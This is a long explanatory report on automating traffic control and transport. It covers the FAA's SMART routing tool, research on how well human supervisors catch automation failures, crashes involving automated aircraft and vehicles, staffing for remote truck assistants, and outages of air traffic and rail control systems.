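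On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, the Virginia congressman whose district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said the agency was using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* quotes him as saying he had learned that controllers had neither helped design the system nor been trained on it.

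A conversation with Bedford later eased some of Beyer's worries, according to Graham (2026) in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. A week after that report, Beyer co-led a letter asking the FAA to pause the tool. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that he still wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified tests. His later position is easier to defend than his first because he asked for evidence about the tool without assuming that software was controlling aircraft.

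The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not say how it would affect the workforce. Officials told Davis that phased testing and employee training took place before the wider rollout. But the controllers who will handle the rerouted traffic are well placed to notice when a recommendation looks good nationally but is awkward in a particular sector.

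### Results so far

The FAA planned a 90-day evaluation of SMART. It added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. By then, according to FAA figures reported by AVweb, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. The FAA handles roughly 44,000 flights a day, so SMART had helped reroute about one flight in 12,000 over those 50 days, although for most of that time it covered only part of the country.

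The FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). The comparison matters because controllers often give crews shortcuts anyway. If rerouting a flight with SMART saves ten minutes against its original flight plan, but the flight would have received a six-minute shortcut without SMART, the system has saved only four minutes.

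The Department of Transportation told The Dallas Morning News that SMART helped a cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas-Fort Worth arrive 12 minutes early by recommending a shorter route to the south. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that a flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. These may be two different flights, or the same flight if it was originally expected to arrive half an hour late. Neither report gives the date of the flight it describes.

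On 1 December, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. When asked what benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, he named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said that the expansion was a response to industry requests to test SMART on other routes, that a safety officer was working on the project, and that the software was separate from controllers' systems.

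That separation is a safeguard because controllers would still have their radar displays and flight data if SMART stopped working. It would protect less against mistaken forecasts, because people might act on one that seemed plausible.

### Is a manager who accepts a proposal exercising judgement?

A manager who can reject a recommendation may still have little influence over the plan. For example, SMART might propose sending twelve flights south of a storm, and the manager might check that the southern route is open and approve it. A northern route might add three minutes to each flight but give a tired controller much less work. If the manager never sees that option, whoever set the software's priorities has made the choice between delay and workload.

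Managers had limited choices before SMART too. Bedford told OPB, in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), that no FAA facility had a unified view of the whole national airspace. A manager with a better forecast may make better decisions, and SMART's recommendations usually concern flights far enough away to leave time to think. Managers also keep their existing displays, so they can look for alternatives if they have time and are in the habit of doing so.

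Records are needed to check whether they do so in practice. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, apparently on a single day, 4 November. The eight rejections are evidence that local managers don't approve everything, but the 86% acceptance rate could mean either that most of the proposals were good or that managers looked closely at only a few.

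To tell the difference, an outside reviewer would need to know the reason for each rejection, how long managers spent on each proposal, how often they changed a proposal or drew up their own plan, and what happened to the flights afterwards. Comparing busy and quiet shifts would be especially useful. If managers rejected 15% of proposals on quiet days and 2% during storms, they might be approving proposals without much scrutiny when mistakes do the most harm.

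In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides in its National Traffic Management Log. The FAA's November announcement did not include an acceptance rate. The agency could publish one each month for each facility without revealing anything sensitive about the software.

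### Can software separate aircraft?

Researchers have gone further in simulation. In 2019 Marc Brittain and Peng Wei trained software to keep aircraft apart in crowded airspace by changing their speeds. It resolved 99.97% of conflicts at intersections and all conflicts where routes merged. At 99.97%, a control centre with 1,000 conflicts a day would still have one failure every three or four days. A failure means two aircraft came too close, which usually doesn't end in a collision.

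In 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun tested large language models on resolving conflicts between simulated aircraft. Their best version could give instructions to the aircraft, store lessons from earlier attempts and explain its choices. It resolved 119 of 120 conflicts, which involved up to four aircraft. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. The explanations might help a controller check a proposed instruction, but a bad instruction can also come with a fluent explanation.

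Project Bluebird, which began in 2021, is a more realistic effort by the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the main British air traffic control company. The partners have built a detailed simulation of British airspace, with at least 10 million flight records to draw on, and are developing AI agents to control traffic in it. They have also designed a test in which human instructors assess the agents, based on the regulated simulator course for trainee controllers.

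An instructor can mark down a plan that keeps aircraft 5 miles apart but leaves no room for error. Counting conflicts would not reveal this flaw. Trainees who pass a course graded this way still need months of supervised work with real traffic before they qualify as controllers, and software would need an equivalent.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has been working on automation at its Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. The centre has used machine learning to predict the routes flights will actually take. Its ARGOS project is meant to find safe instructions for simple traffic and eventually send some of them over a data link, so that controllers can concentrate on harder cases. High-altitude traffic is a sensible place to start because most aircraft there are cruising. Deciding which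 traffic counts as simple is difficult, because an engine fire can complicate a situation even when there are only two aircraft on a quiet night.

### From the simulator to the control room

Simulated pilots usually do what they are told, while real pilots sometimes mishear instructions, take longer to turn, or refuse a route because of a storm ahead. Developers therefore have to show that their software can handle wrong data, late responses and emergencies, as well as heavy traffic.

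Engineers can then run the software in shadow mode, where it receives live traffic data and produces instructions that nobody sends. If the software would have turned an aircraft left but the controller turns it right, engineers can't tell from the real traffic whether the left turn would have been safe, so they have to simulate everything from that point on.

Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. Showing that software fails in no more than one conflict in 10 million would take 30 million conflicts without a failure, by the rule of three. A centre that handles 1,000 conflicts a day would need 82 years to reach that number. Simulators can run that many much faster, but their results apply to real traffic only to the extent that the simulation matches it.

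The software would then need approval. European rules now require EASA to certify equipment that supports separation. In the United States, the lawmakers' letter lists steps they expected for SMART, including a safety risk assessment, a formal decision to put the system into service and, for high-impact AI, an independent review. Software that instructs aircraft should need considerably more scrutiny than SMART, which is a planning tool.

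The safety case would also have to cover software failure. Suppose the software lets one controller handle 30 aircraft, when the limit by hand is 15. If it fails, someone must take over twice the traffic they can manage. Either the centre must keep enough spare controllers nearby, which uses up much of the saving, or the software must always keep aircraft spaced so that no conflicts arise for several minutes after it fails.

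### Remote towers

Controllers in an airport tower decide who may use the runway, largely by looking out of the window. In a remote tower they watch camera images instead, from a building that may be hundreds of kilometres away. In 2015, Örnsköldsvik in Sweden became the first airport to work this way, and London City followed in 2021.

A remote tower moves the controller away from the airport but doesn't automate the controller's decisions. Software can help the controller by labeling aircraft on the screen, highlighting moving objects and improving the view at night. The tower depends on its cameras and data links, and losing them could close the runway. The United States has been slower to adopt remote towers. A long trial at Leesburg, Virginia, ended in 2023 before the system had full approval.

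The largest staffing benefit comes when one controller handles several quiet airports. If two airports each have two flights an hour, and each flight needs five minutes of attention, the controller would be busy for about 20 minutes an hour. If the flights came at random times, both airports would need attention at once for less than two minutes in an average hour. The controller can usually make one aircraft wait, but an emergency at one airport might require closing the other temporarily.

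### Too few controllers

The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many work compulsory overtime. More than 400 people identifying as FAA controllers have warned that the system is at breaking point, according to *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, September 2026). They chose to come forward, so their number doesn't show how common the view is, but their warning is consistent with the shortage and the overtime.

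In 2025 the FAA raised trainees' starting pay by 30%, cut its hiring process from eight steps to five and expected to take on at least 2,000 people that year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Package*. But hiring helps slowly, because recruits usually need two or three years to qualify fully and some fail. This helps explain the pressure to automate in the meantime.

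SMART can relieve only part of that pressure. It accounts for controller staffing, so it can recommend sending flights around a short-staffed sector, but those flights still need a controller somewhere else. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, told KUNR that the tool was a step in the right direction but not a cure for the shortage. Software that kept aircraft apart on its own could reduce the number of controllers needed, but it is much further from approval.

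The shortage also makes new tools harder to introduce well. Controllers have to leave their positions to test and train on them, and a facility that already depends on overtime has few people to spare. The lawmakers' letter reported claims that some frontline staff heard about SMART only days before the launch, or not at all. Giving them more time would have required other people to cover their shifts.

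## Do the people who watch automated systems catch their failures?

People who watch automated systems often catch their failures, but watching a reliable system is hard and prepares them poorly to take over from it. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest, including most emergencies, to people. Operators who once ran a plant by hand now mostly watch it, so their skills fade. When the automation fails, something else is usually wrong too, so they need more skill than usual.

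The operator also loses track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. She also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills.

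### Attention over a long watch

Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The claim goes back to experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which people watching for rare signals missed more of them as time went on. A phone call or a half-hour break restored their performance, but urging them to pay attention did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since 1948.

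In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions and found that people became worse at distinguishing signals from everything else. The average effect size was 0.71, which is fairly large. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause. Tired observers may see less, become more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking. The cause matters in practice because a clearer display won't help someone whose mind has wandered.

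These experiments don't directly predict accident rates. Several classic ones presented about 30 signals an hour, while a safety driver in a good automated truck may wait weeks for a dangerous mistake. A swerving truck is also much easier to notice than a faint flash on a screen.

### Trusting a system that usually works

A person who is wide awake may still accept what the software does because it has been right so often. Psychologists call this automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlooked problems the automation didn't flag, and also followed its incorrect advice. In medicine, a meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from decision aids made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. The figure may be quite different in trucking or rail.

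Bainbridge has more direct support from experiments in which people lose the automation. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them and found that as the software took over more of the task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to resume manual control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the method Onnasch and colleagues used to rank levels of automation can support these conclusions, so the general pattern is more believable than any precise estimate of how steeply the effects grow with automation.

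One older experiment found nearly the opposite. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes how 15 professional pilots flew simulated landings in zero visibility while controlling all, some or none of the flight path by hand. They missed failures only in the part they were flying by hand. Flying by hand takes up attention that a pilot could use for monitoring. But a landing is short and tense, so the result may not apply to pilots who are hours into a cruise.

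### How long does it take to take over?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take control back from software. An earlier analysis of 520 takeovers found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 79 metres in 2.72 seconds and 575 metres in 19.79 seconds.

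Liang and colleagues stop timing at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which may be the wrong response. Slow drivers can also be missed when results are averaged. If 95 drivers in 100 take two seconds and the other five take 15, the average is 2.65 seconds, but a system that allows three seconds gives five of them too little time. A much earlier warning doesn't always help, because drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

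These times start when the system signals for help, but in a silent failure the software doesn't detect its mistake, so it gives no signal. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concerns partial automation, where the driver is supposed to notice such failures unaided. Realistic tests are difficult to design. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car headed towards a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers told participants beforehand that the software might cause collisions. A driver who has just had 10,000 uneventful miles is probably less ready to intervene than those participants were.

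### What airline pilots forget

*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they did much worse at keeping track of the flight without the route computer. Seven misidentified the point at which to abandon the approach, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

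The researchers also blocked the airspeed sensors and disabled the cockpit's alerting system. All 16 pilots noticed something wrong, and 15 diagnosed it. Yet 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the warning that shakes the control column. Recognising a fault evidently takes different skills from flying safely through it. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how much of the weakness automation caused.

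*Flying the Needles* (2016) gives stronger evidence that hand flying gets worse without practice. 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. These results may be compatible with Casner's finding that hand skills last. Casner's team counted only large errors, so a pilot could pass their test and still fly less precisely than before.

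Pilots may not notice when their flying skills decline. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, though they believed they were still highly skilled.

### Four failures with people on board

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two copilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up. The Airbus A330 climbed, lost speed and stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never lowered the nose long enough to recover. The aircraft was already falling when the captain came back from his rest break. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

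The crew had authority and working controls, but they didn't understand what was happening and lacked the skill to deal with it. French investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. The equipment also made the situation harder to understand. At very low measured speeds, the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning, so correctly lowering the nose could make the warning start again.

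The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. A system called MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could oppose it with a switch on the control wheel, but it could act again five seconds after they released the switch. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew in Indonesia, through no fault of their own, lacked the knowledge they needed to oversee it.

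After that crash, Boeing told airlines how to respond, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the backup hand wheel. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crew didn't have time to find another way to recover.

A TuSimple truck veered left across Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, on 6 April 2022 when the driver and engineer on board tried to engage its automated driving system. The truck hit a concrete barrier, but no one was injured. TuSimple blamed human error. It told NHTSA that the computer had not started up properly and that the crew shouldn't have tried to engage the system, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

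According to a *Wall Street Journal* article in the AI Incident Database, an internal TuSimple report said that the truck had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, the command was meant for a point more than 4 km back. The crew made a mistake, but software that accepts such an old steering command is a worse problem. The driver turned the wheel the other way, but in the cab video described by The Drive, the truck had almost reached the barrier by the time he reacted. He had the authority and the controls to intervene, but too little time. The crew also hadn't realised before the swerve that the system wasn't ready. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration closed its investigation without a penalty, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

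In the most recent case, the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 into Avride, which runs automated taxis in Texas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects. Each car had an operator in the driver's seat, but only one crash report mentioned the operator trying to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). Avride told Carrier Management (2026) that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the crashes.

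In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. It acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that sudden sideways moves could leave the operator too little time to prevent a collision. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation when a car approaches a stationary object at low speed. The operator may not have been paying attention, or may have expected the software to stop the car until it was too late to intervene. Cab video could help distinguish between these explanations.

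### The accidents that didn't happen

All four cases are on record because someone failed to prevent a crash, which makes human oversight look worse than it is. Avride's operators failed to prevent 16 crashes. They would have caught 99% if they had prevented 1,600 similar crashes, but only half if they had prevented 16. Avride checked its records of near misses and disengagements before the recall, but the recall report gives no totals.

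The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. However, their notes for the maintenance staff did not mention that they had switched off the motor or that the stall warning had been continuous, so the next crew could not learn from those notes how to handle the fault.

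In October 2008, faulty data made a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots regained control and landed, though no procedure described exactly what they faced. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that procedures and automation wouldn't work without such adaptability, yet designers too often treat it as a source of error to control.

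Automation can also improve safety by preventing errors, which leaves fewer for people to catch. Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues (2022) found in *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior* that airline pilots in a simulator flew better and had a lower workload with more automation, though they looked less at the main flight instruments. Suppose people driving by hand make ten dangerous errors per million miles and correct eight in time, leaving two. If software makes two such errors over the same distance and a bored supervisor catches one, only one remains. The system would be twice as safe, even though the supervisor catches 50% of the errors rather than 80%.

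The lumberjack effect is therefore an argument against relying on supervisors to catch nearly every error, not against automation in general. In the same example, a company that assumed its supervisors would catch 80% of the software's errors would expect 0.4 uncaught errors per million miles, but the actual rate would be one per million miles.

### One assistant and a hundred trucks

Moving the supervisor out of the vehicle makes some of these problems worse. If the video feed and the returning commands add a total delay of half a second, a remotely driven truck at 65 mph travels about 15 metres before it responds to what the driver saw. Remote assistants avoid most of this difficulty because they don't drive the truck.

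A remote assistant has to understand each new scene quickly. One call may come from a construction zone in Dallas and the next from a shoulder outside Phoenix. The assistant hasn't seen the preceding mile and can't feel the trailer pull to one side. If the software prompts the assistant to judge whether a bag in the lane is safe to drive over, the assistant may study the bag and miss the person walking towards it.

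The number of assistants also matters. Suppose 100 trucks each need help once every 10 hours, for 6 minutes on average. Together they make 10 requests an hour, which take 60 minutes to handle, so a single assistant would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

For random requests, queueing theory gives the share that must wait. With *c* assistants and an average workload of *a*, measured in assistants' worth of work:

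P(wait) = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + W), where W = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

Here *a* is 1. With two assistants, W is ½ × 2 = 1, so P(wait) is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one in three. The table assumes that call lengths vary randomly around the 6-minute average.

| Assistants | Share of requests that wait | Average wait for those that do | Waits over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all | Keeps growing | Nearly all |
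| 2 | 33% | 6 minutes | 15 a day |
| 3 | 9% | 3 minutes | Fewer than 1 a day |
| 4 | 2% | 2 minutes | About 1 a month |

Three assistants seem to be enough if the trucks can wait safely. Keeping three on duty around the clock takes about 13 people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

A truck merging onto a highway can't wait for a human supervisor to become free. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models this situation with a formula in which a vehicle goes unsupervised if nobody is available. For the same total workload, two supervisors would miss one request in five, and four would miss about one in 65.

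Remote driving needs far more people than a system with three assistants per hundred trucks. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), one remote driver for every two trucks kept the average wait below 20 minutes. A carrier would save some labour at that ratio, but much less than with the assistants.

All these calculations are optimistic when one event affects many vehicles, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 did. If all 100 trucks needed help at once, three assistants would take more than three hours to reach the last one. Reaching every truck within half an hour would require 17 assistants. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) presents a method for staffing remote support centres that weighs the number of staff against reliability and safety. A national emergency could overwhelm any plausible staffing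 plan. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a case in which 147,000 vehicles need remote drivers at once but only 19,072 are available.

### What would help?

Bainbridge's preferred remedy for fading skill was a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. *Flying the Needles* supports this for pilots. However, Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), which describes a survey of about two dozen airlines, reports that many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on ordinary flights, and that pilots fear an imperfect manoeuvre will show up in the flight data. Less experienced pilots, who need the practice most, tend to get less of it.

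Simulators let pilots practise dangerous failures safely, but only failures the instructor has thought of. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults. Training should therefore include surprises and general methods for working out what is wrong. Practice helps less when a truck's safety driver has half a second to react.

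Better alerts help when a person has time to act on them. Avride sensibly added a collision warning for its operators, but the earlier changes that stop the car from making the dangerous move matter more. A warning, like any other backup, also has to work independently of the driving software, and too many alarms can make operators miss an important one.

Staffing rules can limit both fatigue and queues. Regular breaks and feedback both have good experimental support. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people's ability to detect signals declined much less over 18 minutes when they received regular feedback (a standardised decline of 0.40, against 1.09 without it). For remote assistants, a limit on waiting time would be more useful than a fixed number of trucks per person, because a truck that needs help every hour creates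 ten times the work of one that needs it every ten hours.

The best remedy for trucks and trains is automation that stops safely without human intervention. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as an exception. But a safe stop depends on detecting the failure. TuSimple's truck had no check to reject old steering commands, so nothing triggered a stop. If a failure happened too fast for people to intervene, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was essential, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she concluded that they shouldn't build the system.

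## What has happened when these control systems failed?

When traffic control systems fail by accident, they usually stop or slow traffic without injuring anyone. Most have backups, but a backup often fails for the same reason as the main system. The best-documented cases are from air traffic control.

### One flight plan and two identical computers

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for British airspace. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel for Britain's aviation regulator, traces the failure to two places that shared the same identifying code.

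A flight plan lists named points along the route, called waypoints. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. DVL, for example, stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France. The airline's plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris included Devil's Lake but not Deauville. EUROCONTROL, which distributes flight plans within Europe, then added extra waypoints, including Deauville, and sent the longer version to Britain.

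The software at NATS, the British air traffic control company, worked out where the flight would enter British airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the same code appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that EUROCONTROL had added, then checked Deauville, whose code is DVL. The software accepted Deauville because DVL was in the original plan, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it.

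The system disconnected itself to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, failed in the same way and disconnected too. This took about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it protected against a broken machine but not against an error in the code. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left out that logic, and testing didn't reveal the omission. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one contained this combination of waypoints.

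Staff could type in about 60 flight plans an hour at seven terminals, while the software typically handled 800 in a busy hour. They concentrated on flights already in the air, because controllers needed accurate data about those first. The system held four hours of data in advance, which gave NATS some time before it had to restrict traffic. From 11:00, two and a half hours after the failure, NATS limited British airspace to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 it had lowered the limit to 30.

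Restarting the system didn't help, because the faulty plan was still at the front of the queue and the system read it again. It was a public holiday, so the engineer with the right expertise was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS contacted the supplier more than four hours after the failure, and the supplier estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

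The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. It had little effect on cargo flights, which mostly operate overnight. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure.

NATS defended the decision to shut down the whole system. The software had no way to determine whether one flight plan was faulty or many, so continuing might have sent controllers more bad data. The panel thought the system should have been able to set the faulty plan aside. The panel's argument is stronger, because engineers could design a system to isolate one plan, alert staff, and shut down only if other plans failed too.

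NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, costing £10.75 million a year, could do 80% of the software's work by hand. To pay for themselves, they would have to prevent a failure this costly every seven to nine years. NATS also pointed out that typing so many flight plans would introduce more errors. The panel agreed that hiring the extra staff wasn't justified on cost or safety grounds.

### When the mistake reaches the backup

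Seven months earlier, a failure had shut down the US system that distributes Notices to Air Missions (NOTAMs), which warn pilots about hazards such as closed runways. The FAA (2023) found that contractors had unintentionally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with a backup. The damage affected both databases, so the backup did not hold a good copy.

During a computer outage, the FAA passed on notices through a telephone hotline overnight, but the hotline couldn't handle the morning traffic. The agency halted domestic departures from 7:15 to 8:50 on 11 January 2023, according to Recommend, a travel trade publication. Claims Journal reported in *FAA Says ‘Unintentionally Deleted Files’ Prompted Computer Outage* (2023) that the outage disrupted more than 11,000 flights.

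The agency later added a one-hour delay before changes reached one of the backup databases. The delay gives staff time to notice damage before it spreads, but the backup may lack the latest notices. This is a sensible trade because staff can re-enter an hour of notices much more easily than rebuild a database.

Norfolk Southern, one of the largest American freight railroads, had a similar failure on the same day as NATS, and parked its trains for most of 28 August 2023. It said a vendor was doing maintenance on its data storage when a software defect made both the primary and backup systems unresponsive. The railroad restored its computers that evening but expected some effects on customers to last a couple of weeks.

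Crews could still drive the locomotives, but they needed movement authorities. Dispatchers working by radio and on paper can issue these for a few trains but not for a whole network.

A radio failure can also stop trains. On 31 May 2021, a fault in the railway radio network stopped trains across the Netherlands for the rest of the day. Drivers and signallers use this network for emergency calls, so without it a train may have to stay where it is even if its brakes and the signals work.

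### The lines into Philadelphia

Controllers at a facility in Philadelphia guide aircraft into and out of Newark, one of New York's three main airports. On 28 April 2025 they lost radar and radio contact with those aircraft for up to 90 seconds. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the main telecommunications line had failed and the backup had not taken over immediately. The controllers' radar screens went dark again for about 90 seconds early on 9 May.

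At 250 knots, an aircraft travels more than 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds. Pilots could only follow their last instructions, look out for other aircraft and rely on TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system. No aircraft collided, but several controllers took leave for trauma, which worsened an existing staff shortage. The two failures lasted about three minutes in total but contributed to months of reduced traffic. The FAA limited Newark to 28 arrivals an hour and later to 34, partly because one runway was under repair.

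*Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA announced two separate fibre routes and a satellite backup in July 2025. The facility lost its communications again fourteen months later.

Early accounts of the outage on 21 September 2026 said that the main circuit had failed and that officials then found a break in the backup. The Straits Times' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup* gives a later account from the FAA. The main circuit had been producing error messages, so the agency switched to the backup on 20 September while its telecommunications contractor, L3Harris, looked for the fault. The next morning, a construction contractor working for New Jersey Transit cut the backup cable near New Brunswick. Duffy initially blamed a crew from Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, which denied responsibility.

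The FAA stopped flights bound for airports in New York, Philadelphia and Boston after a telecom line outage. Newark received no arrivals for eight hours, and more than 100 flights diverted to other airports, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of US flights disrupted as telecom line outage hit airports* (2026). About 9,500 US flights were late or cancelled that day. The outage did not cause all of those delays, since thousands of US flights run late on a bad day without one. On 12 November, for example, nearly 7,000 were delayed.

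### How much does a second line help?

Suppose that two lines are each down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If they fail independently, the share of time when both are down is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 0.0001%

This is about half a minute a year. As with a truck's two brake controllers, a shared cause, such as a digger cutting two cables in the same trench, makes a joint failure much more likely. If *u* is the share of time each line is down and *b* is the share of that downtime with a shared cause:

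share of time both are down ≈ *bu* + ((1 − *b*)*u*)²

| Share of downtime with a shared cause | Both lines down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 0.0011% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| All | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |

If only 1% of the downtime has a shared cause, the two lines are down at the same time for about eleven times as long as independent lines would be. Engineers can reduce shared causes by giving each line a different route, supplier and software.

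The September outage had a different cause. According to the FAA, the two lines had unrelated problems, but engineers had taken one out of use before the other failed. With only one line in use, the chance of having no communications at any given moment is the chance that this line is down. In this example that is 0.1%, a thousand times the chance with two independent lines in use. A facility that can't safely lose its communications therefore needs a third connection before engineers take either line out of use.

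### A router in Arkansas

L3Harris caused the longest nationwide halt to American departures since September 2001 while replacing old equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 13 November 2026. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had tried and failed to install a new router on 21 October. When he tried again in November, a fault he didn't know about in the main fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread over a backup copper line into the wider network, as FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reported.

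A router sent about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that control high-altitude traffic. Separate lines couldn't protect the centres because the messages spread through the whole network, and controllers reported that the problem sometimes affected both their main and backup lines.

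L3Harris, however, says that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Closer supervision of technicians should help if the installation was mainly at fault, but if the routers were, others could fail even when installed correctly.

Some evidence favours the contractor's explanation. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned, according to WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*. The FAA afterwards disabled a suspect function on about 60 others. But 68 devices of the same model were already running when this one failed, so the incompatibility may cause problems only under particular conditions. The FAA's analysis is preliminary.

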